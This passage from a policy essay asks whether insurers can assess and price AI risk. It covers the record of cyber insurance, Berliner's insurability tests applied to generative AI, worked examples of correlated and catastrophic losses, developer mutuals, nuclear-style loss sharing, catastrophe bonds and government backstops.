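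### Cyber insurance, the closest precedent

Cyber insurance has a much worse record. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in 2012 to help the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them.

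Cyber insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, because data on losses is scarce and soon out of date, and proper technical assessments are expensive.

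The article makes a strong case that these insurers were poor assessors, based on the history of how they collected information, set prices and reacted to losses. But it doesn't compare attacks on insured and uninsured companies, so it can't show whether insurance made security better or worse overall.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain defences, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. However, Trout and colleagues concede that insurers might have blunted the ransomware surge by imposing firmer requirements earlier. Insurers seem to have become strict only after losing a lot of money.

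Trout also defends crude pricing, arguing that a premium based on company size or the scale of deployment still rises as a company does more with AI, and so discourages recklessly fast growth. This is true, but such pricing gives a company no reason to make any particular deployment safer.

Allen largely accepts the critics' account and argues that cyber insurers failed because they had no means of verification. They couldn't see inside their customers' systems, didn't pool incident data systematically, and never agreed on standards an auditor could check. Allen wants governments to license IVOs to fill this gap for AI. That recommendation suits Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS project, but the diagnosis is still plausible because Schwarcz and Wolff also blame the failure to check what policyholders said. But they conclude that governments should themselves require audits, tests and incident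 reports rather than wait for insurers.

If Allen is right, insurers can't replace auditors, because an insurer needs an audit before it can price the risk. But insurers could make auditors more careful, because an insurer that loses money after relying on a lenient certificate has good reason to reject that auditor's work in future, whoever paid for it.

### Who gets to see the assessment

An insurer assesses a company to decide what to charge, and normally has no duty to tell the public what it finds. If an underwriter discovers that a hospital's AI agent can be tricked into revealing medical records, it can refuse to insure the hospital without disclosing the flaw. The hospital can then keep using the agent or look for an insurer that checks less thoroughly. The underwriter also has little reason to investigate harms that the policy excludes, or the part of a loss above the policy's limit.

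Weil would require insurers that act as verifiers to disclose their risk assessments, and would make them liable for false ones. He notes that insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators. But those filings describe products, and publishing the weaknesses of one developer's systems would be a much bigger step. Disclosure could also make insurers less thorough. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed records of incidents because people suing the policyholder might obtain them. A disclosure duty would therefore have to specify what insurers must investigate and record, since vague assessments would otherwise be the safest to disclose.

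Liability for false assessments doesn't depend on insurance. A legislature could also make an IVO pay when it carelessly certifies a dangerous system, which would give the IVO some of the financial exposure that Weil says it lacks. The IVO would then need enough capital to pay, or its own insurer.

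## Can insurers price unknown and catastrophic AI losses?

An insurer has to estimate how often an AI system will cause harm and how much that harm will cost, as would an IVO that had to pay for certificates it issued carelessly. Both have little data to use, because AI claims are still scarce and the systems keep changing. An insurer also has to allow for a fault in one model that leads hundreds of customers to file claims at once, and for accidents that cost far more than any policy pays.

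### How generative AI does on the standard tests

In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed nine tests of whether a risk is insurable. The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank whose members run insurance companies, applied them to generative AI:

| Test | What an insurer needs | Findings for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, in a predictable pattern | Hard to judge when nobody validates the systems properly |
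| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | Bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and misinformation could make it high |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the rate | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | To know roughly what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage the risk |
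| Adequate premiums | A price that covers its costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes the price up, which hurts small businesses |
| Acceptable limits | To offer as much cover as customers want | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that is lawful, under settled rules | Copyright, liability and AI law are all changing |

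All the worst ratings went to actuarial tests, the first five in the table. The worst rating means that a risk is uninsurable under traditional models. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a summary of the same research, singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. But the Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and thinks insurers can cover generative AI with specialised products and better ways of assessing risk. It is less concerned about older kinds of AI that do one narrow task, such as prediction or classification.

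The association also surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. Companies that had suffered a severe failure of generative AI were more interested in insurance than the rest, while frequent minor failures made little difference. This could be adverse selection, with the riskiest customers coming forward first. Or companies may respond to a severe failure by becoming more careful and buying insurance, in which case these customers may be no riskier than others.

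### Pricing without a claims history

Insurers have covered new technologies without a loss history before. American insurers formed pools to cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s, and Lloyd's underwriters insured the Early Bird communications satellite in 1965. But insurers tend to start cautiously. The Early Bird policy covered only damage before launch, and the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, had narrow terms and very low limits.

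Trout and colleagues think frontier AI moves too fast for insurers to learn the right price from claims. They report that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Claims over last year's agents would be a poor guide to what this year's agents will cost insurers. Incidents also seem to be getting worse, from made-up refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

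Insurers would therefore use test results in place of the missing claims data. The underwriter would start from the agent's scores, adjust the price for its design, safeguards and industry, and add a charge for faults it shares with other customers' agents. Model providers could supply data on how much the customer uses the agent.

The simplest version of this calculation multiplies four numbers: the tasks the agent does in a year, the share it gets badly wrong, the share of those mistakes that leads to a paid claim, and the average size of a claim. As an invented example, suppose a customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year and gets 0.1% of them badly wrong. If one in 500 of those 1,000 mistakes leads to a paid claim, and the average claim costs $50,000, the insurer should expect to pay two claims a year, for a total of $100,000.

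Insurers can estimate the error rate from tests and get the number of conversations from usage data. Neither source tells them how many mistakes will lead to claims, because that depends on who gets hurt, whether they notice and what the courts decide. If one mistake in 100 leads to a claim instead of one in 500, the expected cost is $500,000.

Even the error rate is hard to estimate when errors are rare. ElevenLabs went through 5,835 tests to get its policy. An agent that passed that many tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about one in 2,000, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 500 failures in a million conversations, assuming the tests resemble the conversations.

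Scores are probably more useful for comparing customers. If one agent fails three times as often as another on the same tests, it makes sense to charge its owner more, even if the underwriter can't predict how many claims either will produce. The insurer can then correct its overall prices as claims arrive. To speed this up, Trout and colleagues want insurers to share a database of incidents and governments to require companies to disclose severe ones. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine explains in the Geneva Association's report that such information matters more for AI than it did for cyber insurance, because underwriters can often assess a company's cyber risk from public data, while AI mostly operates inside the company, where outsiders can't see it.

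In May 2026, Abraham and Sharkey predicted that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated. They may well be right about small, frequent losses, because an insurer that gets enough claims can correct a bad estimate. Disasters that happen once a century are too rare for insurers to correct their estimates this way.

### When one fault hits everyone

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $5 million loss. Its expected annual cost is 1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $50 million, so it has to charge each customer $50,000 before expenses. If the losses are independent, it will get about ten claims a year, and more than 20 in fewer than two years out of 1,000. With $50 million of capital on top of its premiums, it could pay 20 claims, so it would almost never run short.

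Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only risk is a fault that affects all of them. There are no claims in 99 years out of 100, and $5 billion in claims in the other year. The expected cost is still $50 million a year, but the insurer needs almost $5 billion in capital to pay the claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, this adds roughly $240,000 to each customer's $50,000 premium. A reinsurer that also covers earthquakes and hurricanes could provide the cover more cheaply, because the same capital can back several unrelated risks.

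An insurer that doesn't hold the capital has an incentive to charge too little. If it has only $500 million, its owners can't lose more than that plus the premiums, and the customers or their victims bear the rest. It could therefore break even on average by charging its customers about $5 million in total instead of $50 million. Regulators make insurers hold reserves to prevent this, but they can only set the right amount if they know how closely the losses are linked. Until a disaster happens, a reckless insurer looks the same as a careful one because neither gets any claims.

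Real insurers are somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so the largest must account for more than a quarter. If the insurer's 1,000 customers were typical, a fault that caused a loss at every one using the largest provider would cost over $1.25 billion. Most faults would do less damage, because a fault that makes a model misread invoices might not affect a chatbot that gives directions.

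Trout and colleagues advise insurers to track how much of their business depends on frontier AI and, for now, to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model provider. The exclusion is sensible for an insurer that wants to survive, but it also leaves the insurer with no reason to examine the model, the part that most needs examining. A customer whose agent fails after a faulty model update would have to sue the provider, whose contract probably caps what it owes.

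### Losses above the policy limit

Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance a year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but an insurer whose policy has a $10 million limit expects to pay only $1,000 of that. If a $50,000 test led to changes that halved the risk, expected harm would fall by $500,000 a year and the insurer's expected payout by $500. Weil concedes that for harm this far beyond the limit, an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor paid by the developer.

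Insurers also won't be able to tell from claims whether 0.01% was the right figure. Even if the true annual chance were ten times higher, there would still be a 90% chance of a century without the disaster.

The biggest developers have more than $10 million of cover, but far less than $10 billion. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in October that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was significantly lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Even with a $300 million limit, the insurers in my example would expect to pay an average of $30,000 a year, so halving the risk would save them $15,000, less than the price of the test.

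OpenAI was also considering a form of self-insurance, in which it would pay claims from its roughly $60 billion of investor funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A company that pays its own claims has some reason to be careful, but no outsider assesses the risk.

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, on 26 October. The prospectus warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

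Companies list almost every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because investors can sue over any they omit. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the company's insurance, since Anthropic knows what its policies cover. Anthropic has also given some indemnities (promises to cover other people's losses) with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

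### Compulsory cover and a developers' mutual

A government could make developers buy more insurance. If the law required $1 billion of cover in the example above, the insurer's expected cost would rise to $100,000 a year, and halving the risk would save it $50,000, just enough to pay for the test.

But developers can only buy cover that insurers are willing to sell. If insurers will cover no more than $300 million, a $1 billion requirement would stop developers from operating until more capital became available. Some people would welcome that, but a government that wanted to avoid it would be tempted to require only as much cover as insurers already sell, and then the law would change very little.

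Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude, but not against routine mistakes. The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because a developer could otherwise satisfy the law by insuring itself. Trout hopes the few major developers would then all join one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together, but thinks this is unlikely unless the government steps in.

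If five developers each promised $2 billion to a mutual insurer and one of them caused a $10 billion disaster, the other four would lose $8 billion between them. Each would therefore have a strong reason to check on the others, and enough expertise to do it well. But they are also competitors and would hate to show each other their unreleased models, so the mutual might need its own inspectors, who would have to keep what they saw confidential.

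A mutual with five members also has trouble spreading risk, because a single disaster could use up everything they have promised. And since the members own the insurer, they can set its rules to suit themselves. A costly safety measure might not be worth it to them even if it prevented enormous harm above the $10 billion, because the mutual wouldn't have to pay for that harm.

### Sharing the bill afterwards

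American nuclear law shares a loss without pricing all of it first. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor has to buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, no matter whose reactor failed. With around 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

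Operators pay the second layer only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate beforehand whether the yearly chance of one is 0.01% or 0.1%. But a careful operator owes as much as a careless one, and the arrangement mainly encourages operators to monitor each other. Operators did set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although the accident gave them plenty of other reasons to do so.

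The scheme would be harder to run for AI because there are so few developers. To raise $16 billion, six developers would each have to pay about $2.7 billion. They would owe it just after a disaster that might have scared off their investors and customers, so some might be unable to pay. A government could make them set the money aside in advance, but they would surely object to tying up so much.

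### Bonds and government backstops

Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that they lose if a specified disaster happens, and the insurer uses it to pay claims. This brings in capital from outside the insurance industry, but the bond has to define the disaster. An earthquake bond can use the magnitude, but there is no equivalent scale for a rogue AI model. Jia and colleagues report that some insurers are trying policies that pay a preset amount after a specific AI failure, which might work for something easy to verify, such as an outage.

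The usual proposal for the very largest losses is a government backstop, a promise to pay part of the insured losses above some level. The United States created one for terrorism after private insurers withdrew their cover following the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues say the withdrawal froze construction and grounded aviation. They fear a worse outcome with AI, in which a catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

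Under the American terrorism insurance scheme, each insurer pays its losses up to a deductible, and the government pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall cap. If an AI insurer had the same terms and a $1 billion deductible, it would pay $2.8 billion in the $10 billion disaster, and the government would pay $7.2 billion. If the disaster had a 0.01% chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected cost would be $280,000 a year. Halving that chance would save the insurer $140,000 a year, while society as a whole, including the insurer, would save $500,000.

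This is the moral hazard that critics of backstops worry about. But a saving of $140,000 is still enough to pay for a $50,000 test, whereas an insurer with a $10 million limit would save only $500. The backstop weakens the insurer's incentive only compared with full private cover, which nobody seems to be selling. Moral hazard can also exist without an official backstop, because a developer may expect a bailout anyway. Trout calls this charity hazard and counts it among the reasons companies take too little care.

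A government backstop is easier to justify for terrorism, however. The owner of an office tower can do little to stop an attack, so cheap insurance hardly makes one more likely. But a frontier developer decides how much to spend on safety, and free cover for its worst mistakes would encourage carelessness. The government could charge riskier developers more for the backstop, but it would then have to work out which developers were riskier, which is the job Weil wanted insurers to do.
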